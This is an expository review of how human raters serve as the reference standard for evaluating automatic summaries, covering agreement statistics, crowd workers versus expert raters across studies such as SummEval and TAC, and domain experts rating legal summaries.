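# Human raters as the reference standard for generated summaries: experts, novices and pairwise preferences

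## Human judgement as a reference standard

Automatic summarisation uses software to condense a long text into a short one that keeps its main content, for example a news story into three sentences or a consultation with a doctor into a paragraph. Two competent people will summarise the same text differently, so there is no single correct summary to mark a system against. Researchers therefore ask human raters to read and judge the summaries, and treat these judgements as correct when they score anything else. The judgements are the study's reference standard, which many papers call the gold standard or the ground truth.

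Researchers use human raters in much the same way across natural language generation (NLG), the wider field that also includes dialogue, translation and question answering. Most of what we know about this practice comes from surveys of the whole field.

### From ratings to verdicts

In a typical study, several systems each summarise the same set of texts, perhaps 100 news articles. Raters score the summaries or choose between them. The researchers then rank the systems by average score or by how often raters chose their summaries.

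Researchers also use these ratings to test automatic metrics, programs that score a summary without a human reader. They rely on such metrics for everyday work because human raters are slow and cost money. ROUGE, long the dominant metric, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. A newer kind of metric is a large language model (LLM) instructed to act as a judge. To decide whether to trust a metric, researchers check how closely its scores follow the human ratings, a test known as meta-evaluation. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that developers also use metrics to filter training data, pick the best of several candidate summaries and reward a system during training. A flaw in the human ratings can therefore end up in the systems.

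Dai and colleagues describe two ways to compare a metric's scores with human scores when J systems each summarise N texts. At the system level, they average each system's metric scores over all N texts, do the same with the human scores, and correlate the two lists of J averages. At the instance level, they correlate the J metric scores with the J human scores for each text, then average the N correlations.

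How closely a metric agrees with human raters depends heavily on whether the comparison is made between systems or between individual summaries. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) tested a range of metrics on SummEval, a collection of news summaries rated by three experts. On factual consistency, the simplest form of ROUGE had a correlation with the experts of 0.74 at the system level and 0.15 at the instance level. The March 2023 ChatGPT model reached 0.83 and 0.44. Even one expert's correlation with the average of all three fell from 0.97 to 0.71, although that expert's own scores made up a third of the average. Correlations are higher at the system level because averaging over many texts cancels out the errors and peculiarities of single scores. A metric can therefore rank systems nearly correctly and still be a poor guide to which of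 two particular summaries is better.

### Who the raters are

Four kinds of people rate summaries. A trained evaluator is skilled at judging language or summaries, such as a professional assessor, a linguist or a summarisation researcher. A domain expert knows the subject of the text, such as a physician rating a clinical summary. A novice has no special training in evaluation or the subject, and is most often a crowd worker, someone who does small paid tasks through an online platform. An intended reader is someone the summary is written for, and may be an expert or a novice. For example, a note for the medical file is meant for physicians, while a plain-language account of the same visit is meant for the patient. Dai and colleagues use this case to argue that a quality such as comprehensibility needs a different definition for each audience.

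Papers use "experts" for both trained evaluators and domain experts. Dai and colleagues found that in most studies, especially those on news, the word means people with experience in summarisation or language technology. The instructions likewise ask raters to sort mistakes into linguistic types such as "relation error" and "entity error", which help a developer but may not match what bothers a reader. In *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, by Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), the experts who rated German summaries of posts from a telecommunication company's customer forum were two master's students in linguistics. They were a sensible choice for judging grammar and coherence, but a less obvious one for judging whether a summary solves a customer's problem with a router.

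Surveys of the literature cannot clear up the confusion afterwards. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 recent papers by hand. Of those that gave any details about their raters, half had, by the papers' own description, recruited "domain experts". Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, grouped medical, legal, technical and linguistic specialists together as high expertise. Their coders, reading the same papers, agreed on the raters' level of expertise only 52.1% of the time.

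The number of raters varies with their qualifications. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) found two common designs in papers from 2018, one using one to four experts and the other using a larger panel of 10 to 60 readers. They preferred the larger panel for systems that serve the general public, because experts have opinions that ordinary readers may not share.

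### How researchers put the question

On a rating scale, the rater scores each summary on its own, usually from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and often gives a separate score for each of several qualities. In a pairwise preference, the rater sees two summaries of the same text and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. The question may be overall ("which is better?") or an aspect question about one quality ("which is more informative?"). Scores can show that both summaries are bad, which a preference alone cannot. But raters may use the scale differently, one giving a 3 where another would give a 4, and choosing directly between summaries avoids that problem.

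Scales used to be far more common than comparisons. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed papers from 2000 to 2019 and counted 207 evaluations in which raters scored texts one at a time and 72 in which they compared them. Of the more recent papers that Mei and colleagues read, 22% used pairwise comparison, 22% a Likert scale (graded verbal options), 21% a numeric scale and 26% a yes-or-no judgement, with some papers using more than one.

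### Measuring agreement

If raters often contradict one another, their average is a shaky standard. The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It has a well-known weakness, which an example brings out. Two raters each judge the same 100 pairs. In every pair, text A comes from one system and text B from another, and the answers fall like this:

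| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 65 | 15 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 pairs, which sounds respectable. But each of them picks A 80% of the time. Two people who chose at random with that leaning, without reading a word, would both pick A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both pick B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and so would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that point, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

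κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each rater had picked A half the time, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 70 matches would have given a kappa of 0.40.

A kappa near zero does not prove that the raters were careless. If system A is better on most texts, kappa depends almost entirely on the few pairs where B deserves to win. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found an extreme case when two coders recorded whether papers stated the raters' country of origin, which hardly any did. The coders agreed 88.7% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was −0.05. For this reason, van der Lee and colleagues advise researchers to report the plain percentage alongside the corrected figure.

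The corrected figure in that case was Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be used with any number of raters and with missing answers. The researcher can also decide how much each disagreement counts, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts less than a 1 against a 5.

Most of the agreement values reported in the 2018 papers lay between 0.3 and 0.5, according to van der Lee and colleagues, who warn that the papers used different statistics and different thresholds for what is acceptable. The two linguistics students in the forum study started lower. On 50 summaries that crowd workers had put together from forum sentences, they agreed about overall quality 54% of the time (kappa 0.23) and about informativeness 34% of the time (kappa −0.04). After Iskender and colleagues had the two discuss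 their differences, agreement on informativeness rose to 78% (kappa 0.57). They caution that such meetings by their nature tend to produce convergence. Only the 34% measures how often the students agreed on informativeness when rating separately, since the 78% shows that they could settle on an answer together.

Mei and colleagues note that agreement statistics do not distinguish unclear instructions from real differences of taste. Both can lower agreement, but only unclear instructions are a fault that a researcher can fix.

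Rank correlation, unlike raw agreement, measures whether two sets of scores put things in the same order. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Suppose the raters rank four systems A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them B, A, C, D. Of the six possible pairs of systems, the metric orders five as the raters do and reverses one. Kendall's tau is the difference between these two counts divided by the total number of pairs, (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho, which uses the differences in rank position, is 0.80 for the same lists. A strict rater who scores every summary exactly one point below a lenient colleague has a perfect rank correlation with that colleague but a raw agreement of zero.

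### From government assessors to crowd workers

Human ratings have not always had this standing, because researchers long seldom evaluated anything formally. Reiter (2026) recalls in *NLG Evaluation* that in 1990 most papers on text generation contained no quantitative experiment. In *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched 24,291 papers from the main archive of computational linguistics and found that the share with no evaluation fell below 20% only after 2005.

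The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, set the pattern for human evaluation of summaries. It ran the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) from 2001 to 2007 and moved the work to its Text Analysis Conference (TAC) in 2008. Teams ran their systems on the same documents and submitted the summaries. Professional assessors ("trained evaluators" in the vocabulary above) rated how well each summary met the request for information and how well it read, under headings such as grammaticality, non-redundancy and focus. Iskender and colleagues later took their readability questions from DUC.

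Few research groups could afford such assessors, and crowdsourcing offered an alternative. Dai and colleagues cite a project that collected 7,000 judgements from crowd workers in a single day, then needed about ten days to get 4,200 from three students. Iskender and colleagues date the first trial of crowdsourcing for summary evaluation to 2010. Its crowd ratings did not correlate with those of experts, and later studies found the same mismatch. Crowdsourcing still spread, often without any check on its reliability.

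LLM judges are now the cheap alternative, as crowd workers were then. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers from four conferences and found LLM judges in 46% of those from 2025, up from under 1% before 2023. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Schmidtová and colleagues found no such decline in their larger collection, where the share has stayed between 34% and 42% every year since 2018. A lasting fall is not yet established, because the two studies cover different sets of papers and detect evaluations differently, and in the first study only 2025 differs clearly from 2020 after accounting for task and venue.

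Using an LLM judge still requires human raters, because someone has to show that the judge can be trusted. Only 16% of the 2025 papers in Yang and colleagues' collection compared their judge with human ratings. Schmidtová and colleagues found that 38.6% of the papers that used an LLM judge had no human evaluation at all.

### What papers disclose about their raters

To judge how far to trust a reference standard, readers need to know who the raters were, what they had to do and how well they agreed, but papers often leave this out. Among papers from 2018 with a human evaluation, van der Lee and colleagues found that 55% gave the number of participants, 18% described them and 12.5% reported agreement. *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), by the same group, widened the survey to 304 papers. According to Iskender and colleagues, it found that 3% of these papers described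 the raters' demographics, 6% gave details of the task design and 19% reported any agreement score.

Howcroft and colleagues looked at what raters were judging in 165 papers, which contained 478 evaluations of single qualities under 204 different names. They grouped the names by what the papers seemed to have measured and found 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" covered 15 different meanings or combinations of meanings, and "informativeness" covered four, including how much information a text contains and how correct it is relative to its source. The papers gave no definition of the quality in 279 of the 478 evaluations and left out the question that raters had answered in 311.

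The figure of 71 itself depends on human judgement and could easily have come out differently. In the last agreement test before the final round of coding, even the five most consistent coders reached an alpha of only 0.25 on which quality a paper had measured. But the difficulty of counting supports the complaint, because specialists who spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper often could not tell what its raters had been asked.

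Reporting has improved since then but is still modest. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details that a paper might disclose and would expect most studies to give 15 or 16 of them. The median paper gave seven. About 77% of papers stated the number of raters and 46% reported agreement. Both figures are well above those in the earlier surveys, although the samples differ and the coders gave credit for any information at all. About half of the papers described the instructions, and none had calculated in advance how many judgements it needed. Among papers that gave numbers, the median was three raters and 170 items.

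Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an LLM to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers, after checking it against a human-coded set. Researchers reported where the raters came from for 90.4% of the tasks, even if only in broad terms such as "students" or "crowd workers". They mentioned training for only 18.7%, and gave instructions full enough for someone else to repeat the work for 34.1%. They documented raters less well when the task was to evaluate a system's output than when it was to build a dataset, and this gap persisted from 2018 to 2025. Mei and colleagues did not find obviously better reporting in papers that used human ratings to validate an LLM judge.

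## Crowd workers and trained evaluators compared

To find out whether crowd workers can replace trained evaluators, researchers compare the two groups' ratings of the same summaries. Three often-cited studies of this kind disagree. Two found little relation between the crowd's ratings and those of the trained evaluators, and the third found a fairly close match. The trained evaluators were government assessors in the first study, summarisation researchers in the second and linguistics students in the third. Depending on the study, the groups also differed in size, in how much of the source they had read, or in whether they had seen their colleagues' scores before settling on their own.

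### Two workers per summary

The earliest comparison, Gillick and Liu's *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (2010), used summaries that research teams had submitted to the 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC). For each summary, a team's system received ten news articles and a request, such as to describe the newsreader Peter Jennings' lung cancer and its effects, and answered in 100 words. One of eight TAC assessors then scored the summary from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality.

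Gillick and Liu chose eight systems that ranged from the best to the worst and posted the systems' summaries on all 44 topics to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Two workers scored each summary on the same two scales and on a third for content, at a total cost of $55. To keep the task short, Gillick and Liu had the workers compare each summary with two model summaries by TAC's experts rather than with the ten articles.

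Some workers were careless even on this lighter task. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the submissions because workers had finished in under 25 seconds, usually giving everything the same score. Paying 10 cents per summary instead of 7 brought in worse work. Gillick and Liu also warned workers that they would reject scores that strayed from other workers' average. Despite the warning, two workers who scored the same summary for overall quality differed by 2.4 points on average.

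| System | Overall quality, TAC | Overall quality, crowd | Linguistic quality, TAC | Linguistic quality, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 7.03 | 5.64 | 7.27 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 | 5.27 | 6.97 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 | 4.93 | 6.85 |
| D | 4.20 | 6.15 | 4.09 | 6.59 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 | 4.70 | 6.54 |
| F (copied opening) | 3.64 | 7.06 | 6.70 | 7.78 |
| G | 3.57 | 5.82 | 3.43 | 6.33 |
| H | 3.20 | 5.75 | 5.23 | 6.06 |

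System F, a simple baseline, copied the opening sentences of the most recent article until it reached 100 words, ignoring the request and the other nine articles. Both groups rated it the best written of the eight systems, but the assessors ranked it sixth for overall quality and the crowd ranked it first. Gillick and Liu suggest that readability matters more to amateurs, or is easier for them to recognise. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey by Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), cites later work in which Mechanical Turk workers also tended to judge generated text more by its form than its content.

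Crowd workers partly detected the baseline's weakness. When they scored content alone, F dropped to fourth place, although few of the differences in content scores were statistically significant.

Most of the mismatch between the crowd's ranking and the assessors' comes from one system, the baseline F. Gillick and Liu's averages therefore support a narrower claim than their conclusion that non-experts cannot recover the experts' ranking. Without F, the crowd put the other seven systems in the assessors' order except for D and E, which were 0.04 points apart. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.57 with F and 0.90 without it. After Gillick and Liu adjusted for which workers had rated which summaries, D also fell behind G. The mismatch on F is still important because a study especially needs its raters to be right about fluent summaries that do not answer the request.

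The individual scores were much noisier than the averages. Gillick and Liu measured how much of the variation in overall quality scores they could predict from the rater alone and from the system alone. On Mechanical Turk, the rater accounted for 44% and the system for 5%. At TAC, the figures were 28% and 13%. The gap between 44% and 28% exaggerates the difference between the two groups of raters. Workers did only about five tasks each on average, so there must have been more than a hundred of them, compared with eight assessors at TAC, and a regression with a separate term for each rater fits more of the variation by chance when there are more raters.

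The design also favoured the TAC assessors. One assessor scored every system on a given topic, so a strict assessor lowered all the systems' scores equally. On Mechanical Turk, a strict worker could score just one system and lower only its score.

The assessors were not perfectly consistent either. The 4,576 summaries submitted to TAC included 226 identical pairs. The same assessor scored both copies in each pair, and gave them the same overall score in 119 pairs (53%), scores one point apart in 92, and scores two points apart in 15. Assessors could usually repeat a score to within a point, so a crowd could not be expected to match their scores more closely than that.

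### Two consistent panels with unrelated ratings

Ten years later, a larger study, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), collected 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, 1,600 in all. Five crowd workers and three summarisation researchers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (whether the source supports the summary's statements), fluency and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content). This time both groups saw the source article and the same instructions. The crowd workers had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned an average of $12 an hour.

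The workers agreed with one another slightly more than the researchers did at first, with an alpha of 0.49 against 0.41. The researchers' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they reconsidered scores that differed widely from their colleagues'. Fabbri and colleagues then averaged the scores within each group and found a correlation close to zero between the two sets of averages.

In one example from Fabbri and colleagues, a summary about a royal guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The researchers gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, because its facts were right but its wording was faulty. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Another summary of the same story had no faults, and the researchers gave it 5.0 on all four qualities. The workers' average scores for it were between 3.4 and 3.8. Fabbri and colleagues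 suspected that the workers had formed one general impression of each summary and let it influence all four scores.

Developers of automatic metrics responded by dropping the crowd's ratings. In *HaRiM+*, for example, Son, Park and colleagues (2022) tested their metric only on the researchers' scores and noted that other work with SummEval did the same.

Two re-analyses from November 2026 re-examine the discarded ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, confirmed that the two groups' averages are nearly unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07 on the four qualities. But the workers' scores were far from random, since one worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. On relevance, this was slightly higher than the corresponding figure for the researchers (0.60), even after their second round. *Rating Roulette*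 (2025), which calculated alpha separately for each quality, had also found that the researchers' agreement was weak on relevance. They reached 0.80 on consistency but only 0.40 on relevance, where the workers reached at least 0.48.

Narayanan then found that the system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the researchers' average ratings, depending on the quality being rated. For the crowd, it accounted for about 1%, no more than chance would produce. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the crowd's variance, where chance would produce about 6%. The crowd's scores therefore could not be used to distinguish good systems from bad ones, which is the purpose of the benchmark.

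The theory that workers gave their general impression of a summary four times does not explain this. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, write that the crowd rated the four qualities almost interchangeably. Narayanan found a milder contrast, with an average correlation between qualities of 0.54 for the crowd and 0.44 for the researchers. If the theory were right, the workers' scores should at least have followed the researchers' overall average, but the correlation between them was 0.07. Narayanan also ruled out summary length, which had almost no relation to the crowd's scores.

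Narayanan estimates that about 83% of the variance in the crowd's averages is consistent across workers. The source article explains only a small part of that, so the workers must mostly have agreed about differences between summaries of the same article. Yet those differences are unrelated to the system, the length or the researchers' opinion, and it is hard to think of what other property of the summaries the workers could have agreed about.

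One possibility is that a simple data-handling error attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right article. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement figures, but such a mix-up would leave those figures unchanged. This is a conjecture, and Narayanan leaves the cause open. Someone with the original records could check it quickly. Until someone does, SummEval is weaker evidence against crowd workers than its influence suggests.

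Haldar and colleagues report a more alarming number for fluency, where the crowd's alpha against the median researcher was −0.39. The workers probably scored fluency much lower across the board, in an order unrelated to the researchers', rather than preferring the less fluent summaries. Alpha penalises differences in how high the scores are as well as in their order, and the researchers gave nearly every system an average above 4.4 for fluency. Narayanan's correlation for the same quality was slightly positive, at 0.05.

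Whether an automatic judge looks useful can depend on who rated the summaries. Narayanan had six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, score the summaries. The average correlation with the researchers' ratings rose from 0.13 for the smallest version to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd's ratings stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. A developer who had only the crowd's ratings would have concluded that none of these models could judge a summary.

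### How many raters a summary needs

The third study, by Iskender and colleagues, used the German forum summaries. They suspected that earlier studies had used too few crowd workers. Gillick and Liu had used two per summary, and Fabbri and colleagues five. Iskender and colleagues asked 24 crowd workers to rate each of 50 summaries. Another 24 people rated each summary in a laboratory, and so did the two linguistics students.

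Averaging over raters cancels out individual errors just as averaging over texts does, and the Spearman–Brown formula describes how quickly. If r is the correlation between the scores of two single raters, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between that average and the average of another k raters of the same kind. For SummEval's crowd workers, r is about 0.49, so the average of five workers has a reliability of 2.45 / 2.96, or 0.83, which is the 83% given above.

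Iskender and colleagues measured the effect by comparing two rounds of ratings of the same summaries. Three workers rated each summary in the earlier round and 24 in the later one. The researchers drew three of the 24 at random, correlated their average ratings with those from the earlier round, and repeated this 100 times. The correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75, so a team with three workers per summary could have reached quite different conclusions depending on who took the job. When the researchers instead split the 24 workers at random into two groups of 12, the groups' average ratings for overall quality had a mean correlation of 0.87. For most other qualities it was around 0.8 or higher, and the lowest, 0.63, was for how useful the original forum posts were.

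Under the formula, a reliability of 0.87 for 12 workers implies a correlation of about 0.37 between two individual workers. Three workers would then have a reliability of about 0.63, five about 0.74 and ten about 0.85. The gains shrink quickly after that, which fits the paper's recommendation of around ten or more workers per summary.

A larger crowd averages out only the errors that differ from worker to worker. If most workers favor fluent prose, as Gillick and Liu suspected, the average score from 24 workers will reflect that preference as much as the average from two, with less random variation.

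### Why the German crowd matched its experts

With 24 workers per summary, the crowd's average scores correlated moderately to very strongly with the students' scores on all nine qualities. The laboratory group's scores correlated about as strongly with the students' scores, and even more strongly with the crowd's on nearly every quality. Supervision and a quiet room evidently made little difference. SummEval's crowd scores had a correlation near zero with its researchers' scores, so some other difference between the two studies must explain the gap.

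In SummEval, the average coherence scores of the five crowd workers and the three researchers had a correlation of 0.04, and the number of workers cannot explain much of that disagreement. Even if both groups were judging exactly the same thing, the correlation could be no higher than the square root of the product of the two averages' reliabilities. Those reliabilities are 0.83 for the workers and 0.79 for the researchers, which allows a correlation of up to 0.81. The researchers' figure is inflated because they had seen one another's scores, but using their first-round alpha of 0.41 as the correlation between single raters lowers the limit only to about 0.75.

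The choice of summaries probably matters more. Iskender and colleagues used the earlier crowd's ratings to sort their summaries into ten bands, from worst to best, and took five from each. Fabbri and colleagues used the output of 16 systems without selecting it by quality. The researchers scored most of those summaries as good, and twelve systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency.

When summaries vary more in quality, the correlation between two groups of raters rises even if the raters are no better. Suppose two groups judge the same quality and make independent errors of the same size. The correlation between their scores is V / (V + E), where V is the variance of true quality in the sample and E is the variance of each group's errors. If V and E are both 1, the correlation is 0.5. A sample with more very good and very bad summaries might have a V of 4, which would raise the correlation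 to 0.8 with the same raters. The correlations from the German study therefore describe how well a crowd can distinguish summaries across the whole range of quality, and they are likely to overstate how well it can distinguish between several good systems.

A narrow range cannot fully explain the crowd's results in SummEval either. On consistency, one researcher's scores still had a correlation of 0.93 with the average of the other two, and Narayanan's largest judge reached 0.61 with the researchers. So there were differences in consistency that the crowd's scores do not reflect.

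Iskender and colleagues also selected their workers more carefully than SummEval did. Candidates had to pass a German test and then rate four summaries, two very good and two very bad, that linguists on the research team had already scored. They earned points for coming close to the linguists' scores, and 98 of 150 passed. This screened out inattentive workers, but it also favored those who shared the linguists' idea of a good summary, so some of the later agreement between crowd and students came from the selection itself. SummEval's workers qualified by their record on the platform and by living in an English-speaking country, neither of which tests whether someone can judge a summary.

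Crowd workers and students agreed somewhat less on summaries produced by a machine than on those written by crowd workers. Iskender and colleagues generated a second set of 27 summaries with TextRank, an older algorithm that selects sentences automatically. Correlations between the two groups' ratings were 0.12 lower on average, though the drop was statistically significant for only one quality. The crowd workers scored these summaries lower than the students did and complained that they read like the work of a robot.

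On the TextRank set, the metrics' correlations with crowd workers' scores did not differ significantly from their correlations with experts' scores. The authors therefore conclude that crowd workers can replace experts for testing automatic metrics, but with 27 summaries, a real difference could easily go undetected. One common form of ROUGE had a correlation of 0.68 with the students' scores for overall quality and 0.50 with the crowd's.

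### Consensus without correctness

If selection makes such a difference, stricter selection might produce a crowd as good as experts. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) tested this. The study started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers were trained and then judged three summaries on six qualities. To continue, they had to pass an attention check and match the authors' answers with at most one mistake.

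Of the 200 workers, the attention check alone eliminated 62, and only 26 qualified. Those 26 were then offered ten longer tasks, which involved scoring 40 summaries for how well they captured the important information. Twelve workers finished, and finding them had cost $514, or about $43 each.

The twelve selected workers agreed with one another more than three expert researchers who did the same longer tasks, with an alpha of 0.40 against 0.20. Excluding one worker, who usually submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article, raised the workers' alpha to 0.45. In a further task, raters compared each summary with a reference summary and judged how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. The eight selected workers who completed this task reached an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had the same platform record but no further screening.

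Zhang and colleagues then took 50 questions from this last task and compared the selected workers' median answers with those of a group of experts. The rank correlation was 0.03. Workers from CloudResearch, a commercial service that supplies vetted raters, did no better, with a correlation of 0.08. Answers were consistent within each group of workers, and the two groups' answers correlated significantly with each other.

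The 95% interval around the 0.03 runs from −0.61 to 0.65, far wider than 50 independent answers would normally give, and the paper rightly draws no conclusion from it. The individual answers are more informative, because some of the workers' median ratings are clearly wrong. One reference summary remarks that it is rare to have a chief executive who does not speak to the press. The candidate summary reads, in full, "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Raters had to say how much of the candidate's information also appears in the reference. The experts' median was 1, meaning almost none, while the selected workers and the CloudResearch workers both had a median of 5, meaning all of it. In another case the two summaries were identical except for a preposition, and the experts' median was 5 but the selected workers' was 2.

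On the same 50 questions, three OpenAI models of early 2023 had correlations between 0.73 and 0.83 with the experts.

An earlier version of the paper, *A Needle in a Haystack* by Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2022), described the same twelve people as high-quality workers based on their agreement. It already warned that a shared bias can lead raters to agree on wrong answers. After the comparison with experts, the authors changed "qualified workers" in the subtitle to "high-agreement workers".

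Researchers can usually check a crowd's ratings of summaries only against other people's ratings. Stories offer something closer to an independent test, because researchers know which ones a person wrote. Few would dispute that human stories are better on the whole than those by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer used this comparison in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021). According to *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), they found that crowd workers who rated the two kinds of story in separate batches showed no preference for the human ones, while English teachers clearly preferred them under the same conditions.

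The 2023 paper repeated the test with other teachers. Three of them rated 200 GPT-2 stories and then 200 human ones, without knowing who had written them. Three more rated all 400 in random order, in case the separate batches had affected the scores. Teachers again preferred the human stories, except on grammar, where the difference was small. GPT-2 is now several generations old, and teachers might find it much harder to tell current models' stories from human ones. The results still show that a crowd can overlook a large difference in quality that trained readers notice.

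Some crowd workers overlook such differences because they do not read the text. In *STORIUM* (2020), a study of software that helps people write stories, crowd workers agreed very little even about fluency, and the time they took showed that most had not read the context. Workers in *The Next Chapter* (2023) also disagreed widely about the stories, even though they had passed a reading test. The paper attributes this partly to its own instructions, which consisted of two worked examples, with no real training.

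### Recent attempts

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly re-analysed SummEval instead of collecting new ratings from both groups, partly because suitable data are scarce. Narayanan examined 13 collections of human ratings used to validate automatic judges and found that only SummEval let researchers compare two groups of raters on individual texts. Many of the others had merged all their raters' scores into one or had never used two groups.

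The limited new evidence does not favour crowd workers. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowd ratings of summaries. Although the researchers screened participants, ran several pilots and promised a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be easy to spot, only 24% passed it. The paper concludes that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgements.

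*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared groups of raters on a different task, sorting texts into categories using a written codebook. Agreement between language models and the study's human coders varied with the difficulty of the task, much as agreement among the coders did. Crowd workers using the same codebook consistently agreed less with the coders. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting and run several bot checks to keep workers from using a language model to do the task.

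### Agreement after discussion

In both SummEval and the German study, the experts at first disagreed about as much as crowd workers do, and they reached reasonable agreement only after learning what their colleagues thought. In the German study, the meetings raised the two students' agreement on overall quality from 54% to 82%, and kappa from 0.23 to 0.64.

Fabbri and colleagues used a written procedure for rechecking scores when their three researchers disagreed. If one researcher's score differed from a colleague's by more than two points and the other two scores were within a point of each other, the first researcher had to recheck their score. If scores differed that much but no two were within a point of each other, all three researchers looked again. They could see each other's first scores as they did this. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that this might pull scores towards the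 first-round average, and they encouraged the researchers to remain critical.

Discussion can make ratings more accurate, because a rater who has missed a repeated word or a false statement will usually accept a colleague's correction. It can also increase agreement without improving accuracy, when one rater gives way to a more confident colleague or to a majority of two. Alpha rises in both cases, so the rise alone doesn't show that the ratings have become more accurate.

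After the second round, SummEval's researchers agreed well on consistency and poorly on relevance. One rater can show another whether the source supports a statement, but the importance of a detail is more a matter of opinion. If the researchers had simply been conforming, they could have conformed on relevance too, which suggests that at least part of the gain in agreement came from correcting oversights. But the first-round alpha of 0.41 covers all four qualities together, so it does not show how much agreement on each one improved.

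Another test is whether raters who have discussed one set of texts agree better on the next. The German study contains such a test, although it is not described as one. The students discussed the first 50 summaries and later scored the 27 TextRank summaries separately. If the discussions had given them a common standard, they should have agreed more on the second set from the start. On overall quality, they gave the same score to only 22% of the new summaries, with a kappa of −0.04. Kappa was higher than in the first set on four of the nine qualities and lower on five. After another round of meetings, agreement on overall quality reached 85%.

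The sample is small, and machine-made summaries may have raised questions that the first set had not. But the students seem to have settled individual cases without learning to judge summaries in the same way. Someone else applying their criteria to new texts might not get the same scores.

Raters could avoid the problem by discussing a practice set until they understand the criteria in the same way, and then scoring the real texts separately. Their agreement on those texts would show whether the discussion had worked. They could still meet later to correct oversights, as long as the researchers also published the scores from before that meeting.

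## Raters who know the subject

A trained evaluator can see that a summary repeats a phrase or contradicts its source. Important omissions are harder to notice because the rater has to know what should be there. Suppose a hospital writes to a family doctor that a patient has started a blood thinner but does not mention the next blood test. A physician is more likely than a linguist to notice the omission, since the letter reads well and every statement in it is true. Domain experts also have a sense of how much support a claim needs, such as whether one small trial justifies a general statement about a drug.

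Experts' knowledge of the subject can make them poor stand-ins for other readers. They can fill in gaps that would confuse a novice, and they may want details that a novice would find tiresome. When experts disagree with other raters, they may have spotted a real fault or be applying a standard that the intended readers do not share.

### Lawyers on court judgments

In *Legal Case Document Summarization*, Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) used seven programs to summarise five judgments of India's Supreme Court. Two recent law graduates and a senior law academic scored the 35 summaries from 0 to 5 on overall quality, readability and how well they covered six parts of a judgment, including the facts, the precedents, the parties' arguments and the final ruling.

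Many of the summaries were readable but incomplete. DSDR, an older program that picks out sentences from the judgment, had the best overall average, 3.9. Its summaries averaged 4.3 for readability and 4.2 for the ruling, which is the outcome of the case, but 3.1 for precedents and 1.9 for arguments. Legal-Pegasus, a newer program that writes its own sentences, averaged 3.5 for readability and only 1.4 for the ruling.

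The experts' ranking was very different from that of ROUGE, the word-overlap metric. On 100 test judgments, DSDR scored 0.270 on one common form of ROUGE, the lowest of eight strong programs. A version of the language model BART scored 0.330, but the experts gave it 2.8, their second-lowest overall average.

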